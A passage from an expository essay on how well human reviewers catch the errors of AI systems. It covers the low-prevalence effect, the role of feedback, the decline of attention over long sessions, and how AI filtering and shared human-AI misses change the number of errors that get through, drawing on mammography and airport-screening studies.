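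The lack of real consequences in the laboratory may explain some of the change, but it applied to misses and false alarms alike, so it isn't obvious why it would change the ratio so much. I suspect the ratio changes partly because people adjust to rarity in the right direction but by less than the formula requires. If so, this incomplete adjustment helps patients, because radiologists who were better at minimizing their total errors would miss more cancers.

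### Twenty-nine publications combined

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of such experiments so far. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares search at a prevalence of 1% to 30% with search at 40% to 60%, and has enough data to calculate both c and d′.

Caruso and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The minus sign means that people were stricter when targets were rare. The effect varied a lot between studies, and they expect 95% of future results to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, a wide range but entirely below zero.

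For d′, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change. This is some evidence against the idea that people stop much too early, since reviewer A lost two-fifths of her d′ by giving up halfway. But real searchers may lose less than she did because they don't examine items in random order. In the search model described in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, attention goes first to the items that look most like the target, so a hasty searcher skips the least promising ones. Unequal bell curves could also hide a real loss, because they inflate d′ as people become stricter.

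Caruso and colleagues then checked which features of a study were associated with larger shifts. For every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence between the two conditions, the shift in g grew by about 0.5. This fits a gradual adjustment better than a special state that people enter when targets become rare. The shifts did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, between kinds of image, or between tasks with and without a time limit.

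The criterion shift was also larger, by 0.97, in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. That is a large difference relative to the average shift of 1.80, but its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Feedback summaries at the end of each block of trials appeared to make no difference, but all six of those estimates came from one publication.

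I would not rely heavily on the feedback result alone. Feedback was not randomly assigned across the 29 publications, so those that gave it may differ in other ways from those that did not. Caruso and colleagues also ran 24 comparisons, of which about one would be significant by chance. The result is more credible because they set out to test the effect of feedback and had predicted its direction.

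Small, imprecise studies also reported larger criterion shifts than big ones, a possible sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think genuine differences between the studies are the likelier cause, and they argue that no plausible number of unpublished null results would overturn the effect. They are probably right about its direction, but the estimate of −1.80 could well be too large. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons they found, because the original papers had not reported enough data. Most of the rare conditions had a prevalence of 2% to 5%, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about the prevalence of 1 in 1,000 that a reviewer might face after a good AI has filtered the cases.

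### When rare targets seem to multiply

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported what looks like the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't change their judgments.

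The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed their idea of blue. The effect also appeared in more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. Participants who played members of a research ethics board started to reject ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

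Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, the criterion falls when targets become rare, whereas in Wolfe's experiments it rises.

Levari's participants never found out whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether this mattered in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed data from 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every dot and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue if they had feedback and more dots blue if they didn't. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, with one exception. People who had feedback first did not loosen their criterion in the later session without it,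 seemingly because they carried over their stricter one.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, a person notices mainly how often she says "yes". When targets become rare, she says it less, suspects that she has become too strict, and compensates by accepting more doubtful cases. With feedback, she also learns about her errors, and at low prevalence nearly all of them are false alarms. For example, a reviewer who misses 10% of targets and has a 10% false alarm rate would make about as many misses as false alarms at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, she would make about 1 miss and 99 false alarms in 1,000 cases. If she tries to make fewer errors, she will become stricter.

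This experiment is also evidence against slips of the finger as a general explanation. With feedback, people at low prevalence sometimes rejected even the bluest dots, which could be a sign of hasty key presses. But people who started without feedback pressed the "not blue" key just as repetitively and didn't make those errors.

### Does the reversal carry over to searching?

That result might not apply to bags or scans, because people don't have to search for a dot in the middle of a screen. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested a search task, in which people looked for a letter T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. At low prevalence, the 106 participants with feedback missed more Ts and gave up sooner. The 98 without feedback showed no reliable change in either, but they raised more false alarms.

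Caruso and colleagues review several other tasks with similar results. Drivers watching for road hazards showed the low-prevalence effect only with feedback, as did novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, they were no longer stricter, but they did not reliably become looser. Lyu and colleagues mention a similar result for fingerprint examiners, who became stricter with feedback and showed neither effect without it. Loosening without feedback is therefore less reliable than strictness with it, at least outside simple categories such as blue.

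Fleck and Mitroff gave their searchers no feedback, and the Boston radiologists got no verdict after each scan, yet both groups missed far more targets when targets were rare. Like the searchers in the feedback experiments, both groups knew targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff announced on screen before every 200 images whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, and radiologists know from their training that few women in screening have cancer. Feedback is probably just one way of learning that targets are rare. But this knowledge can't be the full explanation, because Levari's warnings about rarer blue dots did not make people stricter.

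### Reviewers who seldom learn what they missed

Someone who checks an AI's output rarely learns whether each decision was right. A translator who overlooks a mistranslated dosage may hear about it months later or never. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for work of this kind. Evidence from tasks with dots and letters suggests that a reviewer with so little feedback might even raise more false alarms as the AI improves. With fewer real mistranslations to find, she could start to mark acceptable phrases as errors, which would waste time.

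I would not count on this to protect anyone. Reviewers usually know that the AI is reliable, because its maker advertises its accuracy or they have used it for months. That makes them more like Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, who read on the screen that tools would be rare, than like Levari's students.

The feedback they do get is also often lopsided. If a programmer rejects AI-written code that was fine, a colleague will probably complain the same day, but if she approves a bug, she may hear nothing until something breaks. Her prompt corrections are then all about false alarms, and on Lyu and colleagues' account this should make her less willing to reject code, perhaps more so than full feedback would. That is a guess, since these experiments gave people either complete feedback or none, and Lyu and colleagues say the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback remain unknown.

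A wider idea of what counts as an error helps only with cases that look doubtful. An invented court ruling in an AI-drafted brief can look exactly like a real one until the lawyer looks it up. Whether she does depends on her quitting threshold, which is how many citations she checks before deciding the brief is sound. It is mildly encouraging that Cox's participants without feedback searched for just as long when targets became rarer. But targets in his rare condition still appeared in one display out of five. Few lawyers would keep using an AI that invented rulings in that share of briefs, so the finding may not hold for the rarer errors they would be checking for.

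## Does attention decline over a long session of review?

A lawyer may check the first ten citations in a brief carefully and the last ten carelessly, even if invented rulings are no rarer at the end. Research on this kind of decline began with radar operators. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on airborne radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A 1944 Royal Air Force report said that detections dropped about 30 minutes into a watch for submarines and 45 minutes into a watch for aircraft.

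In 1948, Mackworth described a laboratory version of the job. Air force observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the occasional jump of two steps. The session lasted two hours. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in these observers. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

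### Signals that vanish and images that stay

The double jump of the clock hand in Mackworth's vigilance test lasts only a moment, but a mammogram, as Wolfe observed, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. By 1971, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded from existing experiments that detections don't decline at all when the signal stays in view.

It would therefore be a mistake to add Mackworth's 10% for a long session to the misses that rarity causes in a search task. The sum would also count some misses twice. Mackworth's observers may have missed some double jumps because the jumps were rare. Wolfe's volunteers had to look through a great many images to see even a few rare tools, so their miss rate already includes any decline in attention as they searched.

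In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how rare targets were and measured how performance changed over the session. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Rarity greatly changed people's criterion for reporting a target. People became only a little stricter over the session, though more so when targets were rare, and their sensitivity (d′) did not fall.

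### Why detections might fall

The best-known explanation, resource-depletion theory, is that concentration is hard work and uses up mental energy faster than the observer can replace it (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008). If so, the observer's ability to tell signals from non-signals, measured by d′, should decline, and it should decline most when cases arrive quickly.

Underload theories instead hold that attention lapses because monitoring is dull, so the decline should be steepest when cases arrive slowly. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed an intermediate account, in which the observer's capacity stays the same but her control over it weakens and more of it goes to daydreams. If so, an interruption such as Mackworth's telephone call should restore her performance at once, whereas an exhausted observer would need time to recover.

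An observer may also report fewer targets over a session because she learns how rare they are, even if her attention doesn't decline. If she starts out expecting too many targets and then adjusts, her hits and false alarms fall together while d′ stays the same. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. Observers tended to report more signals than there were at first, and their reports then fell towards the true number. If Craig is right, much of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing as people learn how rare targets are. The decrement should then be weaker in experienced radiologists, who already know this.

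### Does d′ really fall?

The theories disagree most clearly about d′, and for decades the evidence conflicted. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that d′ fell only in fast tasks that required people to compare each item with one they remembered. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 42 studies and found that d′ fell in most conditions.

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these falls were not real, because observers in vigilance tasks raise so few false alarms. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 4 and sees 200 harmless cases in each half of a session. In the first half her criterion is 1, so she finds 84% of the targets and probably raises no false alarms. Her criterion then rises to 2, and in the second half she finds 50% and again raises none. Since d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead. Her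 measured d′ then drops from 3.8 to 2.8, although only her criterion has changed.

They supported the argument with an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals. One group also occasionally saw the names of other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared only these names with the targets, people had become more reluctant over time to call a name a target, but their d′ had not fallen.

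Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the reasoning and methods of Thomson and his co-authors. *The vigilance decrement* partly agrees with this criticism, because Thomson's team left out much of the older research. But it accepts that a very low false alarm rate can make d′ appear to fall.

Lapses of attention can have the same effect. Suppose reviewer A, who has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, stops paying attention to one case in five and answers "absent" each time. Her hit rate falls to 72%, her false-alarm rate falls to 8%, and her d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.99, even though she performs as well as before on the other cases.

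Hits and false alarms alone can't distinguish lapses from a real loss of d′, but varying how obvious the targets are can. An observer whose d′ has fallen misses more of the faint targets but still catches the obvious ones, while one who lapses on a fifth of the cases also misses about a fifth of the obvious targets. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied this test to 356 people, who judged the gap between two marks on a screen at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute. The researchers chose a fast, noisy task to make a fall in d′ more likely. Over time, people became stricter about answering "present", lapsed more often and guessed "present" less often when they lapsed, but the study found decisive evidence against a fall in d′. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, also pointed to the criterion and to lapses as the general causes of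 the decrement.

Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues disagree. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), they had 56 people watch a stream of images and report any that stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Over time, the criterion rose and d′ fell. But they calculated d′ conventionally, so lapses could have produced some or all of the fall.

The resource-depletion theory is hard to test partly because it is loosely stated. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes it as qualitative and vague at best. Computational models have to be more precise. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, used a model in which a person is either attentive or inattentive on each trial. When attentive, the person estimates the evidence with some error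 and compares the estimate with a criterion, and during a lapse in attention, the person guesses. The researchers then find the mixture of errors, criterion, lapses and guesses that best fits the person's answers early and late in the session. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* used a similar model on a visual task and attributed a clear decline to stricter criteria, lapses and changes in guessing.

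Gyles and colleagues used a task closer to checking figures in a report. On each trial, people saw four three-digit readings for 1.5 seconds and judged whether their average suggested a problem. By the last four minutes, people were lapsing more often, but their estimates had become more precise. These changes partly cancelled out, and their answers changed very little.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that nobody can sustain attention perfectly, so some lapses may be unavoidable. The important thing for a reviewer is being able to recover from them, which is easier when she sets her own pace.

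### A million mammograms

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately and usually go through a batch in the same order. If both tire, they will be at their worst on the same women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* is the protocol for a trial of a simple remedy, in which one reader would start from the other end of the batch. The trial ran at 46 centres from December 2012 to November 2014 and included 1,194,147 women, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 that reversing the order had not increased the number of cancers found.

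The trial was a good test of the remedy, but it could have failed to detect even a large decline in readers' performance over a batch. Suppose each reader's miss rate rises steadily from 20% of cancers at the start of a batch to 30% at the end. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, 6.33% of cancers will get past both readers when they read in the same order, and 6.17% when they read in opposite orders. Reversing the order would therefore catch one more cancer in every 600. The half of the trial that used opposite orders had roughly 6,000 cancers, so the gain would be about ten, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

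In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to look directly for a decline. They analysed 360 readers' decisions on 1,069,566 women, counting how many women's mammograms each reader had examined since the reader's last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. Most readers took more than two hours to read 200 women's mammograms.

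| Women read since last break | Share of women the reader wanted to call back | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As a session went on, readers became faster and called back fewer women, but the number of cancers they found did not fall significantly. Because only about 1% of the women had cancer, nearly all the women they stopped calling back were healthy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves over a session and recommend that readers choose their own breaks.

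The study's estimates are compatible with a small decline in detection. The estimated odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women read (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). That compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4% over 100 women and about 8% over 200, where the interval runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women did find a significant fall, of 5% over the first 100 women. This is nearly the same as the 4% that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found, although they present the two results as partly in conflict. Neither study randomly assigned women to positions in a session, and the Norwegian researchers could not rule out that radiologists were saving difficult cases for later. The English team had a better check because half of the batches had been read in opposite directions, so they could confirm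 that the fall in callbacks did not come from differences between the women at either end.

The changes during these sessions look much like those that occur when targets become rare. The readers became stricter and spent less time searching, while d′ showed no corresponding fall. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore propose extending Wolfe and Van Wert's model, with its criterion and quitting threshold, to time on task. They suggest that English readers miss few additional cancers as they become stricter because they start out so willing to call women back that the first women they stop calling back have only minimal signs.

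The readers could also stop when they felt tired, so the results come from people who felt able to carry on. A hospital that forced everyone to read 200 cases without a break might get worse results.

### Airport screeners with longer sessions

Airports can track detection through a shift because their software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues used it in a four-month study at an international airport (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the 20 minutes that European rules normally allow.

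The two groups found almost the same share of planted targets, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell only when screeners were working quickly, which they did for about 15% of the images. The long sessions averaged only 35 minutes, though, because screeners could stop when they were tired and often had to stop for other reasons. The results are therefore better evidence about half an hour of screening than about a full hour.

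At another airport, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) also found a decline only under a heavy load. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace it held steady.

These results are hard to reconcile with underload theories, which predict the steepest decline when there is least to do. They don't fit resource depletion well either. Buser's screeners answered faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a hand search, whereas exhausted people should slow down. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's 2020 theory, in which searchers conserve energy by using less of it on each image. A 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues found the same pattern in professional screeners over four hours. After the first hour, they had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and answered faster.

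Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted targets shown to 1,482 screeners over two years, enough data to measure even a tiny decline. Sessions lasted up to 25 minutes. The hit rate fell reliably with time, and faster under a heavy load. In their model, a typical screener's hit rate falls from 86.9% to 86.6% when an image comes one standard deviation later in the session. A screener one standard deviation below average finds only about 80% of targets. An airport would gain far more from better selection and training than from shorter sessions.

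Tests with planted targets may understate the decline, because the software tells screeners at once whether they found or missed each target, and Mackworth's observers declined less when they got feedback. Someone who checks AI-written contracts without feedback might decline more than these screeners did.

Fatigue over a whole working day is a different problem from time since the last break. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, also found more major discrepancies late in shifts. Shorter review sessions would not necessarily help a reviewer who is already late in a long shift.

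### Rarity compared with time on task

For people who work at their own pace, there is better evidence that they miss more targets when targets are rare than that their attention declines over a session. Cytologists' and radiologists' miss rates were 13 to 18 percentage points higher when targets were rare. If detections fall by 4% over 100 mammograms, a reader who starts by finding 80% of cancers would still find about 77%. Meuter and Lacherez found a larger drop of 7 points, but only when screeners had a heavy load and had been screening for half an hour.

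The comparison somewhat favors rarity over time on task, because the experiments on rarity compared 50% prevalence with 5% or less, a change few workplaces go through. However, a better AI can easily make errors ten times rarer, while working sessions don't become ten times longer.

Time on task probably matters more when the reviewer doesn't control the pace. Someone who watches an AI agent's actions in real time and must stop it before it deletes the wrong file is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, however much she trusts the agent. If she reads a log afterwards instead, she can pause and reread, but she can't prevent the deletion.

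The decline over a session might also be steeper when errors are very rare, as it was in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. Targets made up about 1% of cases in the English mammography data, and planted targets made up about 2% of images in Buser's study, so neither study can show how well a reviewer keeps detecting errors over two hours when only one case in 1,000 contains one.

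## How does an AI filter change the frequency of errors a reviewer meets?

One target in 1,000 cases would be a high rate for someone who reads what an AI has cleared. The actual rate depends on the overall prevalence, p; the AI's hit rate, s; and its correct-clearance rate, q, the share of target-free cases it clears. The AI's false alarm rate is 1 − q.

Targets make up a share p of all cases and the AI flags a share s of them, so flagged targets are ps of the whole caseload. The AI also wrongly flags some harmless cases, which add (1 − p)(1 − q). Prevalence in the flagged pile is the targets divided by everything in the pile:

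ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The cleared pile holds the targets that the AI missed, p(1 − s), and the harmless cases that it rightly cleared, (1 − p)q. Its prevalence is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)q]

These two figures are the AI's positive predictive value and its false omission rate.

Suppose an AI with s = 95% and q = 90% sorts 100,000 cases, of which 500, or one in 200, are targets. It flags 475 of the targets and 9,950 of the 99,500 harmless cases. The flagged pile holds 10,425 cases at a prevalence of 4.6%, or one in 22. The cleared pile holds 89,575 cases with 25 targets, or about one in 3,600. Compared with the unsorted cases, targets are about nine times as common in the flagged pile and about 18 times as rare in the cleared pile.

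Raising the AI's hit rate mainly lowers prevalence in the cleared pile. If the hit rate rises from 95% to 99%, the cleared pile has only 5 targets, or one in about 18,000, while prevalence in the flagged pile barely changes, from 4.6% to 4.7%. To make targets common in the flagged pile, the AI has to raise fewer false alarms. While targets are still rare there, flagging multiplies their prevalence by roughly s/(1 − q), so an AI with a 10% false alarm rate can't raise it more than tenfold even if it catches every target.

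### Removing half of the mammograms

Wolfe made a related point in a 2025 editorial, quoted by Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*. If 0.4% of the women screened have cancer and an AI removes half of the mammograms, prevalence in the remaining half only doubles, to 0.8%. To reach the 50% that is usual in laboratories, an AI would have to send reviewers fewer than one scan in 100 and still keep nearly all the cancers.

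It isn't clear how much a rise in target frequency from 0.4% to 0.8% would help. In Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, the criterion shifted in proportion to the difference in frequency, measured in percentage points, so a rise of 0.4 points would barely move it. In Mitroff and Biggs's phone game, detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so any doubling would give about 30% of the gain from a tenfold rise. The meta-analysis has little data on targets this rare, and the game's players were not radiologists.

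In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI on just over a million Norwegian scans from 2004 to 2021, all of which radiologists had already read without it. The scans included 7,789 cancers, or one per 131 scans. Radiologists had found 5,977 of these at screening. The other 1,812 were interval cancers, diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them. The prevalences below are calculated from the study's counts.

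| Share of scans the AI clears | Cancers in the cleared pile | Prevalence in the cleared pile | Prevalence in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 363 | 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% |
| 70% | 732 | 1 in 970 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1,038 | 1 in 780 | 3.3% |
| 90% | 1,539 | 1 in 590 | 6.1% |

As the AI clears more scans, cancer becomes more common among both the cleared scans and those left for radiologists, because the newly cleared scans are more suspicious than those already cleared and less suspicious than those that remain. More cancers also end up among the cleared scans, which radiologists may never read. If radiologists read only the 1% of scans that the AI scored as most suspicious, prevalence would be 39%, close to laboratory conditions, but those scans contained only 51% of the cancers.

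Deferring uncertain scans to a radiologist may hardly change prevalence. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published results for a mammography model in which 8.6 cancers were found per 1,000 scans where the model was uncertain and 9.8 per 1,000 where it was certain, a difference that could easily be chance. A radiologist who reads the deferred scans gets different cases but sees cancer about as rarely as before.

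### A larger share of fewer errors

In confirmation review, where items are not sorted into piles, prevalence is the AI's error rate. A more accurate AI can leave fewer errors in the finished work even if the reviewer becomes much worse at catching them. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and the reviewer misses 16% of the errors, as volunteers did at that prevalence in the 2005 baggage experiment. Of the 100 errors, 16 remain. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewer's miss rate rises to 30%, as the volunteers' did, 3 of the 10 errors remain.

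When a filter removes attacks, the person reviewing what remains can miss a larger share of them but a smaller number. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because as automation removes attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss those that are left. But 1% of 300 emails is 3 attacks, while 20% is 60. Missing all 3 would let through no more attacks than missing 5% of the 60.

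The share of malicious emails that staff miss matters more to the attacker. Someone who sends a single malicious email cares about its chance of working, which is higher at a company whose filters leave staff almost nothing to catch. Sawyer and Hancock consider whether an attacker might deliberately make attacks rare for this reason.

The number of errors that remain is the number of outputs × the AI's error rate × the reviewer's miss rate. It rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks:

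new miss rate / old miss rate > old error rate / new error rate

In the example, the error rate fell tenfold, while the miss rate less than doubled. The improved AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, so even if the reviewer stopped reading and missed them all, fewer errors would get through than the 16 she used to miss.

A small improvement to the AI can increase the number of errors that get past the reviewer, especially if the reviewer is very good. Suppose she misses 5% of errors when 2% of outputs are wrong, and her hit rate falls by 30 percentage points with every tenfold drop in prevalence. If the AI's error rate halves to 1%, she misses 14% of errors, and the number she misses per 1,000 outputs rises from 1.0 to 1.4. A reviewer who initially missed 40% would miss 49%, but the number missed would fall from 8 to 4.9.

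The total number of missed errors can also jump if people stop checking. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer misses 16% of the errors, about 3 get through in every 1,000 outputs. If the AI improves to 1% and the company then drops the review, 10 get through. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that a company could have good financial reasons to drop it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that as errors become rarer, it costs more to pay people enough to keep looking for them. A rational manager might therefore accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers engaged.

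Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what an ideally sensible reviewer would do. The longer she checks a draft, the likelier she is to find an error in it, with diminishing returns. She stops when another minute of checking costs more than it is expected to save. The share of all drafts that go out with an error is then

κ / (c − R)

κ is the average time the reviewer takes to find an error when one is present, c is the loss from an error that goes out, and R is the time needed to repair one she finds, all in minutes. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

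The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer misses 8.5% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, she checks less and misses 42%. In both cases, between 8 and 9 errors get through per 1,000 drafts, so a better AI saves her time without making the work more accurate. She stops checking only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, and further improvement then reduces the errors that remain.

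For this ideal reviewer, the total number of missed errors is on the boundary between rising and falling, so some misplaced trust is enough to make it rise. Suppose 10% of the AI's drafts are wrong and she knows this. The next version gets 5% wrong, but she believes the figure is 0.5%. She stops checking, and the errors that get through rise from about 8.5 per 1,000 drafts to 50. Lijo tested a similar situation with an AI as the reviewer. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This result supports the model's logic but is not evidence about people.

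A large improvement in AI is therefore unlikely to increase the total number of missed errors through the low-prevalence effect alone. The total is more likely to rise when reviewers overestimate the improvement or employers stop paying for the review.

When a reviewer sees only flagged cases, total misses also include the targets the filter cleared. Suppose she would miss 20% of the 500 targets, or 100, when reading all 100,000 cases. With the filter, she never sees 25 of the targets, so to miss fewer than 100 in total, she has to miss fewer than 75 of the other 475, or less than 15.8%.

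*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* uses 114,229 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, to compare the cancers lost when an AI clears scans with the extra cancers radiologists could find in the rest. With the AI set to clear 75% of the scans, the cleared scans included 141 cancers that radiologists had caught in ordinary practice. Radiologists had missed only 66 cancers in the remaining scans, so even perfect reading of those could not have made up the loss. With the AI set to clear 36%, the loss was 30 cancers, and radiologists had missed 129 in the remaining scans. They would have to find 23% of those 129 to offset the loss.

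### Errors that are hard for both

These calculations assume that a reviewer catches the AI's mistakes as often as any other target. But a tumour faint enough for the AI to miss will probably also be harder than average for a radiologist to spot.

Suppose 450 of the 500 targets in the example are easy and 50 are hard, and the AI still misses 25 overall. Suppose also that a reviewer who misses 20% of targets on average reads the whole cleared pile.

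| Targets | Number | Missed by the AI | Reader's miss rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 9 | 15% | 1.4 |
| Hard | 50 | 16 | 65% | 10.4 |
| All | 500 | 25 | 20% | 11.8 |

The reviewer misses nearly 12 of the 25 targets that the AI missed, compared with the 5 she would miss at a rate of 20%. This is because hard targets make up 64% of the AI's misses but only 10% of all targets. The AI doesn't influence her here, and their errors are unrelated among equally difficult targets, so difficulty is the only link between their errors.

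Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this as a formula:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the targets that are hard for the AI are also hard for the reader. In the example, the AI misses 5% of targets and the reader misses 20%. The product of these rates is 1%, or 5 targets, and the covariance of 1.35% adds almost 7 more. If the AI were worst at the targets that people find easy, the covariance would be negative, and the reader would catch a larger share of the AI's misses than of targets overall.

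At about a minute per case, roughly the pace of English screening radiologists mid-session, the reader would need almost 1,500 hours to read the cleared pile and would find about 13 targets, or one every 113 hours. A miss rate of 20% is also optimistic for someone looking for one target in 3,600 cases.

Making an AI better on easy cases does little to solve this problem. In an example by Strigini and colleagues, with invented but realistic numbers, a radiologist using detection software misses 18.9% of cancers. Easy cases make up 90% of the total. If designers cut the software's failures on them tenfold, the radiologist still misses 18.7%. The same improvement on the hard 10% lowers her miss rate to 17.1%.

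*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to check whether clinicians and an AI make errors on the same cases before they start using the AI. In their worked example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinician therefore fails to correct 20% of the AI's errors, about twice her overall error rate. Such an audit has to be very large. With these error rates, Amoei and colleagues would reject an AI if shared errors were more than 1.2 times the number expected by chance. A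 clinician and an AI whose errors were unrelated would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

### Do people and AI really miss the same cases?

In breast screening, AI and radiologists often miss the same cancers. In San Francisco, radiologists had missed 82 (37%) of the 223 cancers in the larger pile of scans that the AI cleared, but only 10% of the cancers that it retained. If the errors had been unrelated, about 38 cancers would have been missed by both, instead of 82. The gap was wider in Norway, where an AI that cleared 70% of scans cleared 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 34.5% of the interval cancers. The original pairs of readers had found 83% of the cancers that the AI did not clear, but only 15% of those that it did. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024),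 as summarized by Amoei and colleagues, reports that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

Some of these shared misses were probably not mistakes. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where the tumours later appeared. Of the 19 that an AI had rated low-risk, 12 showed nothing suspicious even then, so even an alert reviewer could not have caught them.

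Leaving the cleared scans unread also does less harm when the filter and radiologists miss the same cancers. The San Francisco pile of cleared scans contained 223 cancers, but radiologists had also missed 82 of them, so the filter would add 141 misses. A hospital can't cite this overlap as evidence both that clearing scans is safe and that a radiologist's second look would make it much safer.

The overlap between AI and human errors is far from complete. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those that people missed had a median of 21 mm. The study selected cases of disagreement, so it can't show how common they are, but it does show that people can catch some small cancers that an AI misses.

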